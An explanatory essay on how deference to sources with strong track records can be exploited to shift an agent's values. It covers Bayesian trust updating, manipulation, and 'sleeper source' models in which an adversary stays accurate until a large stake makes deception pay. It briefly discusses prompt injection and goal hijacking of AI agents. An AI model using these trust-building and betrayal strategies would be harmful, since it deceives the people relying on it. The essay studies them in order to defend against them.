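# Deference to Sources with Good Track Records as a Route to Value Hijacking

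## Testimony, track records and value hijacking

To defer is to take something as true, or as worth pursuing, because someone else says so. People defer to doctors, newspapers and weather services, and software agents defer to databases and other agents. Most of them give more weight to sources that have been right before. This is sensible, but it makes value hijacking possible, in which a source is accurate about matters the agent can check and then uses the trust it has earned to change what the agent cares about.

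In a hypothetical case, an agent (a person or a program) runs a regional grain reserve that buys and stores grain, then hands it out in lean months to towns, farms and nomadic herders. The agent's adviser is a grain trader. Every Monday the adviser predicts whether the price of wheat will be higher or lower a week later, and the agent then checks the prediction against the actual price. The first eighteen predictions are all correct. In the nineteenth week the adviser tells the agent, without offering an argument, that the herders' interests do not matter and that a well-run reserve gives them no weight. The agent does not know that the adviser expects to buy cheaply whatever grain the herders do not receive.

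### Testimony and why agents need it

The adviser is a *source*, meaning a person, publication, AI system or anything else whose statements an agent may take as evidence. The Monday forecasts are *testimony*, statements offered as true that the hearer may believe because this source made them. The adviser's *track record* is the history of statements that the agent has checked against outcomes, so far eighteen correct out of eighteen. The remark about the herders is also testimony, but it isn't part of the track record because nobody has checked it.

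"The herders' interests do not matter" also differs in kind from factual forecasts such as "The price will rise", because it is a *normative claim*, one about what is good, right or worth aiming at for its own sake. Grammar is a poor guide to the difference. "You should buy before October" sounds normative, but to an agent that already wants cheap grain it means only that buying early will get it, which can be checked against the October price.

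*Epistemic deference* is believing a factual claim because a trusted source asserts it, and *normative deference* is adopting a normative claim for the same reason. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish the two, and neither does the 2022 essay *Dangers of deference*, which counts believing what people say, following their orders and adopting their intents or stances as forms of one activity. Philosophers tend to separate them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a friend's word clearly justifies believing that a taco truck is open, but it is much less clear that it justifies believing that eating the truck's carne asada is morally wrong. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divide the two sides of the debate into pessimists, who find something wrong with relying on others' word about morality, and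 optimists, who think moral testimony is acceptable if other testimony is.

There is no such dispute about the need for epistemic deference. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought no kind of reasoning was more common or useful than reasoning from other people's reports. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason, which is that nobody has the time, mental capacity or material means to master every subject. They add that people will increasingly get their knowledge through AI agents that rely on other AI agents, which lengthens the chain of sources but doesn't remove the need for deference.

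In the grain reserve example, timing is another reason to rely on testimony. A price forecast is useful only before the agent can check it, so an agent that waited to verify every forecast would always buy after the price had moved. Checking a forecast also relies on testimony, because the agent reads a published price list instead of watching every sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony describes the resulting regress, in which confirming what Alice said requires Bill's word, and trusting Bill requires Carly's.

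Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists grant a presumptive right to believe, which lapses when the hearer has a reason for doubt. A track record matters on either view. To a reductionist, a long run of confirmed statements is a positive reason to believe the speaker. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer can go and look, and after a few such visits can believe what he says about pets without checking. To a non-reductionist, a bad record is a reason for doubt.

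Language models also respond to track records. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three models received claims from sources described as professors or as ordinary members of a group, with strong, poor or unknown records. The stated record influenced every model more than the source's title did. A professor with a poor record influenced the models less than a source with no description.

### The simplest rule, and what it leaves out

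How much should eighteen correct forecasts count for? The simplest answer starts from ignorance. Before the first Monday the agent treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what follows from that. After s correct statements out of n, the estimated reliability is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

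as though the agent had seen one success and one failure before it began counting. Eighteen out of eighteen gives 19/20, or 0.95. Computer scientists use the same starting point for trust between programs. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) models one agent's trust in another with a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates that begins flat and narrows as successes and failures accumulate.

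The next step applies the estimate to a new yes-or-no claim. Suppose the adviser says that the eastern harvest will fail, which the agent had thought 20% likely. Suppose also that the adviser is as reliable when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Then the adviser would say "it will fail" with probability 0.95 if the harvest were going to fail and with probability 0.05 if it were not. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 19. The agent's odds were 1 to 4; multiplied by 19 they become 19 to 4, which is a probability of 19/23, or about 83%. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, set out the same step as a formula, which they take from the philosopher Eric Olsson:

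new belief = R × p / [R × p + (1 − R) × (1 − p)]

Here R is the mean estimated reliability of the source and p is the agent's earlier belief in the claim. When R is 0.95 and p is 0.20, the result is again 0.83.

For a source that has given n correct answers and made no mistakes, the likelihood ratio is n + 1. After 98 correct answers in a row, the same 20% belief would rise to 96%. Adding two mistakes to a record of 18 correct answers lowers the ratio from 19 to about 6.3, and the 20% belief then rises only to 61%.

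In the nineteenth week, the adviser asserts that the herders' interests do not matter. Suppose the agent, which is unsure about many moral questions, had given this claim a 20% chance. With R at 0.95 and p at 0.20, the formula leaves the agent 83% confident that it may let the herders go hungry. The formula has terms for the source's reliability and the agent's earlier belief, but none for the subject of the claim. Eighteen statements about wheat prices therefore count as much as eighteen statements about who matters, although nobody has ever checked the adviser on the second subject. Whether anyone could is a separate question.

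When an agent in Olsson's model hears a claim it finds improbable, it lowers its trust in the source as well as raising its belief in the claim. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) illustrates this with a reader who sees an acquaintance assert that vaccines cause autism. She should think a little less of the acquaintance and perhaps believe the claim a little more. This loss of trust offers little protection in the grain reserve case. Working the herder claim through Olsson's equation, with the beta distribution that eighteen successes produce, lowers the adviser's estimated reliability only from 0.95 to 0.944, while the agent's moral belief moves by 63 percentage points.

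A stronger initial conviction helps more, but repetition can still overcome it. If the agent gave the claim only a 1% chance, one assertion raises it to 16%. A second assertion of the same sentence raises it to about 67%, even after the model lowers the adviser's estimated reliability. This happens because, as Merdes and colleagues point out, Olsson's model makes the simplifying assumption that successive reports are independent even when they come from the same source, so repetition counts as corroboration. A more careful model would avoid that error but would still have no term for the subject of the claim.

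*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a security framework for networks of AI agents, includes a defense that uses the simple rule. It gives each agent a trust weight between 0 and 1 that rises when the agent is correct and falls when it is wrong. The instructions call these weights the "primary decision factor" and tell each agent to let the most trusted one have the most influence. The instructions don't limit this to particular subjects, which may do no harm when a group of agents answers only one type of question.

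Language models do not always follow the simple rule. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log in which one villager had forecast river levels correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each villager then endorsed explanations of local events, some natural (goat pens caused the summer fever) and some spiritual (burial-ground spirits caused it). Under the simple rule, a claim with a starting probability of 5% should rise to 25% if the better forecaster endorses it and stay at 5% if the worse one does, a gap of 20 points whatever the claim is about. Five of the six models favored the better forecaster on natural causes, by 18 to 30 points. The gap on spiritual causes was never more than 6 points.

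Part of that could be a floor effect, since most of the models gave spirits almost no chance to begin with. Guan repeated the test in a setting where villagers take spirits to exist, and the difference between natural and spiritual claims persisted in four of those five models. So a model can respond differently when the subject changes. But "spirits caused the fever" is still a claim about what happened, and the experiment doesn't show how the same models would respond to a claim about whose fever is worth treating.

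### What counts as value hijacking

*Value hijacking* is a lasting change in an agent's aims that a source brings about for the source's own ends, and that the agent would reject if it knew how the source had done it. If the agent gives the herders less than their share one week but reconsiders the next, it has not been hijacked, because the change did not last. If the adviser sincerely believes that herders do not count and has nothing to gain, the agent has received bad moral advice but has not been hijacked, even though the herders are just as hungry.

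The last condition matters most, and it has a precedent in the philosophy of autonomy, which asks when a person's desires are authentically their own. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes a test by John Christman on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. Christman adds that the lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits self-reflection. A similar addition is needed here, because an agent that has fully absorbed the adviser's view may look back on the episode and approve, since by then it thinks the herders unimportant and is glad to have learned it. That approval would be a product of the change, so it can't show that the change was legitimate. The fair test is what the agent would have said in week eighteen, with its old aims intact,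 if someone had told it that a trader was building up a record on wheat prices in order to talk it out of feeding people.

The definition does not require a false statement. All eighteen forecasts were true, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes more generally that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The definition also does not require the new aim to be bad, because it concerns how the aim came about.

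This makes value hijacking a kind of manipulation, and philosophers have no agreed theory of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential view that manipulation is hidden influence. Alan Strudler's version, which closely fits the adviser, is that manipulation works through a chain of events that has its effect only because the target is unaware of it. The entry also gives the standard objection that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but visible. This counts against defining all manipulation as hidden influence, but value hijacking is narrower. A source that openly nags an agent into new aims isn't hijacking the agent's values unless the agent has missed something about how the nagging worked.

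The herders could lose their grain in other ways that look like hijacking from the outside. The adviser might falsely say that they have moved south and have plenty to eat. The agent would then be *misinformed*, but it would still care whether the herders starve, and learning where they really are would give it reason to send the grain. Misinformation can still do great harm. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fed one scripted falsehood to artificial actors under different declared levels of trust. Actors that trusted the source performed roughly nine hundred futile acts per run because of it, while actors that distrusted the source performed none.

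The adviser's weekly file might instead contain the line "delete the herders from the distribution list", and the agent, if it is a program, might execute it. This is *prompt injection*, in which a program receives text as data but obeys it as a command. Marchal and colleagues describe the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a language model retrieves. Prompt injection needs no track record, since a stranger's file would work as well, and the program need not come to believe anything about herders. Security researchers also use a broader term, *goal hijacking*, which *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) defines as an adversary redirecting an agent from its intended objective to another, even while the agent's reasoning stays coherent. The adviser's method could count as one way of doing this. But goal hijacking is defined relative to the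 objective someone intended the agent to have, and value hijacking relative to what the agent itself would accept.

*Sycophancy*, agreeing in order to please, works in the opposite direction. If the agent already disliked the herders and the adviser called this wise, the adviser would be confirming an existing aim and failing to offer a correction that might have been useful. The agent can also be the sycophant. It might tell the adviser that herders do not matter but go on feeding them, in which case its aims have not changed.

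Honest *persuasion* is the hardest to tell apart from value hijacking, because it too can leave an agent with lasting new aims. Suppose the adviser had argued that the herders hold large stores of their own, that the towns have none, and that fairness therefore favors the towns. The agent could check the stores and think about the principle, and the argument would be just as good coming from a stranger. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, describes the manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". The adviser in the grain case gave no reason for disregarding the herders, so any support for the claim must come from the eighteen forecasts.

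## What a record of accuracy does and does not show

The agent in the grain case has eighteen correct price forecasts and must decide how far they support whatever the adviser says next. To get from "it has been right" to "it should be believed now", the agent needs three premises:

1. The source was right because it has skill at the questions it answered.
2. That skill applies to the question it is answering now.
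3. The source is sincere, meaning that it is saying what it believes.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold. A liar, for instance, may be highly skilled and know the right answer perfectly well.

### Skill or luck

An agent without expertise can check an expert's past answers if it can later observe whether they were right. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) offers this as a solution to the puzzle of how a novice with no usable opinions on a subject could grade someone else's answers. Most people cannot work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and they come true, the novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, an agent that cannot forecast wheat prices can check a forecast by reading the price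 a week later.

The inference is weaker when each prediction has only two possible outcomes and the novice sees only some of the predictions. *Stock Scams and Pascal's Triangle* (2007) gives a version of a well-known fraud story in which a stockbroker with no skill writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half of them that a certain stock will rise and the other half that it will fall. The broker then drops the 512 people who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten rounds one person is left, whose ten forecasts were all correct. In the mathematician John Allen Paulos's version, which van Maanen retells in *Letters from a clairvoyant*, the broker starts with 32,000 letters and after six rounds asks the remaining 500 people for $500 each. Van Maanen traces the plot to a 1954 magazine story. Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, looked for a real case and couldn't find one.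 The closest was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing picks to thousands of people until one of them believed he had a foolproof system.

The last recipient saw ten correct forecasts out of ten, so Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 11/12, or about 92%, for the broker's reliability. But the broker sent 2,046 forecasts in all, of which 1,023 were right, and for that full record the rule gives (1,023 + 1) / (2,046 + 2), or exactly one half.

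Even without seeing other people's mail, the recipient could make a better estimate than 92%. An unskilled broker, whether guessing or running the fraud, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending any particular person ten correct letters. A broker who is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. Ten correct letters are therefore evidence of skill, since they are about 613 times as likely if the broker is skilled. The mistake is the uniform prior, because people who can predict the stock market correctly 95% of the time are extremely rare, if there are any. If one unsolicited tipster in 10,000 could do it and the rest had no skill, ten correct letters would raise the probability of skill only to about 6%.

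A good record is no evidence of skill if the agent hears of it only because it is good. Ellenberg gives the example of mutual fund incubation. A company runs many funds privately, opens the successful ones to the public along with their past returns, and closes the others, often without notice. A buyer would see impressive returns whether or not anyone at the company had skill. Ellenberg reports that these funds do about as well as the median fund once the public can invest. This selection can also happen without anyone arranging it. Paulos told the *Mail & Guardian* that out of a thousand investors, about one will beat the index year after year by chance and will appear on the cover of *Fortune*.

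Early luck can also mislead a whole community. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round every scientist tossed the coin once and forecast the next toss, and everyone could see everyone else's full forecasting record. The scientists then updated on their own tosses and, to varying degrees, on the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. On average they ended up less accurate than scientists who ignored each other. Some had good records early on by luck, and others adopted their views. Opinions soon became so similar that further forecasts could barely distinguish the better scientists from the worse ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for fifty tosses before consulting anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang points out that real researchers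 often can't wait, because experiments are expensive and past predictions are few.

Luck is an unlikely explanation of the adviser's record. A guesser has a one in 262,144 chance of getting eighteen price movements right, so a fraudster would need that many recipients to guarantee one such record. Reaching them all by post would be expensive, but email would be cheap. In 2008, Virus Bulletin's *Predictions about the prediction scam* noted that there was no electronic version. The agent can reduce the remaining doubt by finding out what the adviser tells other clients and by asking questions with more than two possible answers. As Goldman notes, a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

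### Whether the skill covers the new question

Suppose the adviser really can forecast wheat prices a week ahead. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, treat ability as specific to a domain. In their example, a company trusts a technical specialist with analysis but not with the first approach to an important customer. Judging the moral standing of herders has much less in common with forecasting wheat prices than approaching a customer has with technical analysis.

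The premise can also fail within a single subject. The adviser's weekly forecasts might depend on knowing which grain ships are about to dock, which would be little help in forecasting the price five years ahead. An export ban could make the shipping news useless even for next week. In both cases the adviser's skill would be real, but the agent would be relying on it for a question it doesn't cover.

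The statements in a track record, however long, are also never a random sample of the statements the agent relies on. The agent can check only statements with clear outcomes that it will soon be able to see, but it depends on the adviser most for questions it can't check.

### An honest expert and a patient adversary

The remaining premise is that the source is sincere. Sperber et al. (2010) see sincerity as the main difficulty with testimony, because people's interests rarely match exactly and a speaker can sometimes gain by deceiving. A record of correct answers can do little to show that a source is sincere, as a simple example illustrates.

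Suppose the agent thinks that a new source belongs to one of three types. It gives a 50% probability to an honest expert, 45% to a guesser and 5% to a patient adversary, which is as skilled as the expert but intends to mislead the agent at some point. While the agent is checking, the expert and the adversary are each right 95% of the time and the guesser is right 50% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that a source of that type would produce the observed answers, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For ten correct answers the three products are:

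- expert: 0.50 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.2994
- guesser: 0.45 × 0.50¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004
- adversary: 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.0299

After rescaling, the adversary's probability is about 9%, up from 5%. The table gives the probabilities for shorter and longer runs.

| Correct answers in a row | Honest expert | Guesser | Patient adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 30.1% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
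| 10 | 90.8% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 90.9% | under 0.1% | 9.1% |

The correct answers all but eliminate the guesser, whose 45% goes to the other two types in proportion to what they already had. The expert was ten times as likely as the adversary at the start and is still ten times as likely after a hundred answers. In symbols:

P(expert | record) / P(adversary | record) = (0.50 / 0.05) × (0.95¹⁰ / 0.95¹⁰) = 10

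The second fraction equals 1 for a record of any length. Mistakes don't help distinguish the two types, since both make them 5% of the time. Evidence can change the ratio between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and the adversary has made sure that its answers are equally probable under both.

The record is still useful. Suppose the adversary would answer the next question falsely. With no record, the agent should expect a correct answer with probability 70%. After ten correct answers, that rises to 86%, because the record rules out the guesser. But a thousand more correct answers would leave it at 86%, because the remaining chance of a wrong answer comes mostly from the 9% chance that the source is an adversary.

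Evidence about motive could separate the two types. Suppose that four in five adversaries would have money riding on the agent's decision, compared with one in ten honest experts. If the agent discovers that the source has such a stake, the ratio of honest experts to adversaries falls from 10 to 1.25, and the probability that the source is an adversary rises to about 44%. A hundred forecasts could not produce this shift. The stake isn't proof, since some honest experts have one too.

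The other possibility is a test on which an adversary would behave differently from an expert. The adversary in the example is accurate *while the agent is checking*, so the agent could ask questions that the source believes nobody will check but whose answers the agent secretly knows. Suppose an adversary is right only half the time on such questions, while the expert is still right 95% of the time. Five correct answers would then raise the ratio from 10 to about 250, and one wrong answer would lower it from 10 to 1.

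The test works only if the adversary would mislead the agent when given the chance. An adversary that cares only about the herders' grain has no reason to lie about wheat prices, whether or not anyone is checking. It may have a reason to lie about how much grain the herders have stored, so the agent would learn more by having someone count the stores first and then asking the adviser about them. Even that fails if the adversary plans to lie only once, when more is at stake.

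Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguish trust from predictability. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They note that a party may behave predictably only because of outside controls, and that people may be unwilling to depend on it once those controls are gone. The Monday price check is such a control. It gives even a dishonest adviser a reason to forecast accurately, but it does not constrain what the adviser says about herders.

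### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues also divide trustworthiness into three parts, after reviewing earlier work that listed as many as ten. *Ability* is a party's skill and competence in some domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit to itself. *Integrity* means adhering to principles that the person trusting it finds acceptable, so someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity unless the person trusting them accepts that principle.

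Ability corresponds to the premises about skill and its range, while benevolence and integrity are reasons to expect sincerity. Mayer and colleagues argue that the three can vary independently. They describe a highly able manager who is generous to one employee, even at other people's expense, but whose dealings with everyone else suggest little integrity. The employee has good evidence of the manager's ability and benevolence, but may still wonder when the manager will betray them too.

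Correct forecasts are evidence of ability, but they can also look like evidence of benevolence and integrity. A source that provides a useful forecast every week seems to want the agent to do well. Mayer and colleagues list consistent past actions and a match between words and deeds among the things that lead people to judge a party high in integrity, and a patient adversary can supply both with no extra effort.

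Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, uses this three-part division to explain how manipulators win over people who reason competently. Several of his examples involve Alex Jones, the host of the conspiracy-theory broadcast InfoWars. In 2015 Jones claimed that the US government had used bombs on troops that turned them gay, and told new listeners to search for "pentagon tested gay bomb". Anyone who did would have found articles from the BBC and *New Scientist* confirming that the military had once considered such a weapon, but not that anyone had used it. A listener who checked quickly would have seen what looked like support for Jones's outlandish claim from respectable sources. Porter argues that when a shocking claim turns out to be right, people remember it better than they remember an accurate weather report.

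Manipulators can even let the audience check the evidence. On a Flat Earth Society forum, readers learn to calculate that the curve of a round Earth would hide Chicago from the Michigan shore, and then see a photograph of Chicago taken from there. They can check the arithmetic and take the photograph themselves, but may never question the assumption that links the two. Porter adds that manipulators inflate their credentials or, if they have none, tell the audience that credentials don't matter.

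Manipulators try to seem benevolent by telling their audience it is unusually intelligent, or by claiming to protect it from some danger. Jones, for example, says he is fighting an information war on his listeners' behalf. They try to show integrity by professing the audience's political values and by telling emotional stories about what they have given up, because people treat rare acts of sacrifice as especially good evidence of character.

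The grain adviser has less to fake than Jones, since the adviser's ability at forecasting prices is real. Only the good intentions are false.

### Why fact-checking fails

Porter argues that once someone trusts a manipulator, fact-checking will often fail and may backfire. His example is Beth, who trusts InfoWars and reads there that the Grammy awards lied about Taylor Swift breaking records. Later she sees a BBC article saying that Swift did break them. Porter expects Beth to keep her belief and to trust the BBC less, because it contradicts something she thinks she knows.

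The formula from Olsson's model shows when this would happen. Suppose Beth starts undecided and considers InfoWars 95% reliable and the BBC 70% reliable. The InfoWars story raises her belief to 95%, and the BBC's correction lowers it only to 89%. The correction would backfire, strengthening her belief, only if she thought the BBC was wrong more often than right. If she considered the BBC 40% reliable, its article would raise her belief from 95% to about 97%.

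Porter cites mixed evidence. His evidence for backfiring is a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler, in which corrections made some ideological groups believe the corrected claims more strongly. He also cites a 2017 study by Swire and colleagues, in which people, including Trump supporters, believed some of Donald Trump's statements less after learning they were false. A third study, by Walter and Tukachinsky, found that corrections work less well when people considered the source of the misinformation credible. This supports Porter's weaker claim that trust in the source blunts a correction, which doesn't require backfiring.

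A fact-checker could in principle expose Jones's false claims, but a patient adversary poses a different problem. If the grain agent hired a fact-checker to review the adviser's eighteen forecasts, the fact-checker would report that all eighteen were correct, and the agent would trust the adviser more.

Porter's alternative is *trust undercutting*, attacking the evidence that made the manipulator seem trustworthy. He suspects that it is easier to show that a manipulator lacks benevolence or integrity than to take apart a whole worldview. Research on broken trust gives this some support. In Washington University's *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, Kurt Dirks, who studied apologies and denials with three colleagues, says that once people attribute a breach of trust to a lack of integrity, they give it more weight than any later show of repentance. In the grain case, undercutting would mean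 telling the agent what the adviser stands to gain from cheap grain, which is also the evidence about motive that the three-type example calls for. But a manipulator can use the same method just as well against an honest source, so the agent would need some way to check accusations about motive.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Beth has two sources that contradict each other, and she can't settle the matter herself. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks what could justify a novice in believing one expert over the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, track records, and signs of interest or bias.

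A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, so the expert's arguments are of limited help. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert has a rebuttal to every point and the other never does, that is some evidence of who knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

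Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If a follower is just as likely to repeat the guru's opinion when it is false as when it is true, the follower's agreement adds no evidence, just as the patient adversary's tenth correct answer doesn't help distinguish it from an honest expert. Adding more such followers doesn't change this, so Goldman denies that creationists would deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists just because there were more of them. Credentials have a similar limitation, because they amount to agreement by the people who awarded them.

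Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Once a novice has verified a few experts, it can also rely on them to train and assess others whose records it has never seen. But if one of the verified experts is a patient adversary, the novice will also trust whomever the adversary recommends. Records are also often unavailable. Goldman admits that a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot look up how often each has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the whole project, and doubts that novices in such cases will reliably reach better justified judgments.

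Of the five, interests and biases bear most directly on sincerity, and Goldman notes that a novice can often find out about them fairly easily. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers may not have lied, since, as Goldman points out, interests can distort sincere opinions too. Either way, a favorable report from a study funded by a drug company is weaker evidence for the novice than the same report from someone with nothing to sell. The grain agent could apply this lesson by asking what the adviser buys, and from whom.

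## Sources that are honest until it pays to stop

The patient adversary in the three-type calculation intends to mislead the agent at some point, but the calculation doesn't specify when. A *sleeper source* is a source like this one, which is accurate for a time so that the agent will believe it when it misleads. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) works out when such a source benefits most from ceasing to be honest.

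### Friends, enemies and stakes

In Sobel's model, a sender and a receiver interact over many rounds, some of which matter more than others. In each round, the sender knows something the receiver needs to know, such as whether the price of wheat will rise, and makes a statement about it. The receiver acts on the statement to the extent that it believes it, then learns the truth. The sender is either a friend, who wants the receiver to get things right, or an enemy, who wants it to get them wrong, and the receiver doesn't know which.

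The enemy would gain by lying in any round in which the receiver believes it. But a friend never lies, so the first lie the receiver discovers identifies the sender as an enemy, and the receiver ignores the sender from then on. The enemy therefore tells the truth as long as being believed again is worth more than lying now, and lies when a round is important enough. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find the same sequence in the models that followed, where the sender typically builds trust first and then destroys it by exploiting it.

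Sobel also concludes, more optimistically, that two parties can work together for a long time without a binding contract, even if one is an enemy. The receiver can't observe motives, so a sender becomes credible only by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives both kinds of sender a reason to be useful.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) illustrates this with an example. A board fills a post for five terms, choosing between two candidates each term. The safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per term. The other is worth 1 in a term when they behave well and 0 in a term when they behave badly. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that this second candidate is loyal and will always behave well. A disloyal candidate prefers to behave badly, but would rather hold the post and behave well than not hold it.

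For a single term the board would choose the safe candidate, because the risky candidate is worth only a third on average. Over five terms it appoints the risky candidate for the first four. A disloyal candidate behaves well for three terms, behaves well or badly with equal probability in the fourth, and behaves badly in the fifth. After three terms of perfect conduct the board still puts the chance of loyalty at one in three, since a disloyal candidate would have behaved just as well. Good conduct in the fourth term raises it to one in two. Despite this uncertainty, the board's expected total is about 4.17, compared with 2.5 from appointing the safe candidate every time.

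A disloyal candidate tosses a coin in the fourth term because being certain to behave well and being certain to behave badly are both unstable. If all disloyal candidates behaved well in that term, the board would learn nothing from it and would refuse the fifth appointment, so they would gain nothing by behaving well. If they all behaved badly, the board would take one term of good conduct as proof of loyalty, and a disloyal candidate could get the fifth appointment by faking it.

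So the board can sensibly rely on a candidate whose loyalty it doubts, as long as it relies on the candidate's incentives and watches for when they change. An agent that takes the first three terms as evidence of good character is mistaken, but the mistake does it no harm until the end.

A very good reputation can make lying safer. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a sender that always wants the same response, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions even when the risk of infection is low. When the risk is low, an agency with a weaker reputation sometimes says so and sometimes issues a false warning. An agency with a very strong reputation warns every time, and the public still believes it. By then, admitting that the risk is low would improve its reputation too little to be worthwhile.

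### When waiting pays

A version with only two rounds is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the receiver believes the enemy in the first round and will go on believing it until it lies. If the enemy lies, it gains the stake for that round. If it tells the truth it loses the same amount, because it has helped someone it wants to harm. One lie ends all trust, so nothing more can be gained after it. The stakes are s₁ and s₂, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit gained next round. The enemy's choices in the first round are worth:

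- lie now: s₁
- tell the truth now and lie next round: −s₁ + δs₂

Waiting is better for the enemy only if δs₂ > 2s₁, meaning the discounted second stake is more than twice the first. This is because an enemy that waits gives up the gain from lying the first time and also helps its target. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second stake must be more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, times the first. If the stakes are 100 and 200 tonnes of grain, lying at once is worth 100 and waiting is worth 80, so the enemy lies at once. If the second stake is 300 tonnes, waiting is worth 170, so it waits.

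People often trust a new source with something minor before they trust it with anything important. In this model, the size of the first stake matters less than how fast the stakes grow. A receiver that goes from a stake of 1 to a stake of 1,000 gets one honest answer and no protection, because any enemy will wait for the second round to lie. If the stake doubles each round, it grows more slowly than the factor of 2.2, so an enemy does best to lie in the first round, when the damage is 1. After ten doublings, the stake has passed 1,000 and the receiver has lost very little to enemies. If the stake triples each round, an enemy does best to stay honest until the stake stops growing.

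Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) reach a related result in *Starting small to communicate* for the reverse problem, in which the party taking the advice has hidden motives. When the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best if the stakes start small and rise at a pace that leaves the party with hidden motives indifferent between acting on those motives now and continuing to cooperate. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes are and the faster they grow.

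The two-round version is too optimistic for the grain reserve because it assumes that honesty hurts the enemy, whereas the adviser loses nothing by forecasting wheat prices correctly. In that case, the enemy compares s₁ with δs₂ in the first round and waits whenever the second stake is more than about 1.11 times the first, so doubling the stakes no longer exposes it. The receiver would have to raise the stakes by less than about 11% a round, and would need more than 65 rounds to reach a stake of 1,000.

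If the adviser wants only the herders' grain, no schedule of wheat forecasts will give it a reason to lie early. The receiver can still limit how much is at stake at the end, for example with an influence cap, which restricts how far any one source can move the receiver.

### Experiments with advisers who can lie

The experiment in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) bears on whether people behave like Sobel's senders. It put players in groups of five investors and one adviser for twenty rounds. Each investor could keep 7 units or invest them. Investing paid one unit for each person who invested, plus the project's quality, which ranged from 0 to 5. The adviser received an imperfect signal of the quality and recommended investing or not. Unless the quality was 0, the adviser earned 10 if everyone invested and 2 otherwise.

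The adviser's interests conflicted with the investors' when project quality was low. In a project of quality 1, full investment gave each investor 6 units, one less than if they had done nothing, but gave the adviser the full 10. An adviser who cared only about the current round would have recommended investing. Advisers usually held back when investing was sure to hurt their followers, though they still gave harmful advice fairly often. Many also held back when investors could have profited only if nearly all of them joined in. This restraint helped the advisers later, because investors were more likely to follow those who had recommended investment less often.

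Cooper and colleagues also tested how much a greedy adviser would earn by replacing some of the advisers with a program that recommended investing whenever its signal was above 0. This would be an adviser's best policy if only the current round mattered. The program earned no more than the human advisers did, because it lost followers by giving bad advice. In a final stage, the experimenters moved the human advisers to new groups, whose members could see the advisers' history. Investors were less likely to follow advisers who had given more bad advice to their previous group.

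This supports the first half of Sobel's account, in which people give up a gain now to be believed later. It provides less evidence about the second half, because no round was worth much more than the others, so there was no obvious moment to exploit that trust.

The game in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) included such a moment. It also had twenty rounds, but the fifth counted for five times as much as any other, or ten times in one version. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were machines that always sent true messages. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the truth. After each round, the receiver found out whether the message had been true.

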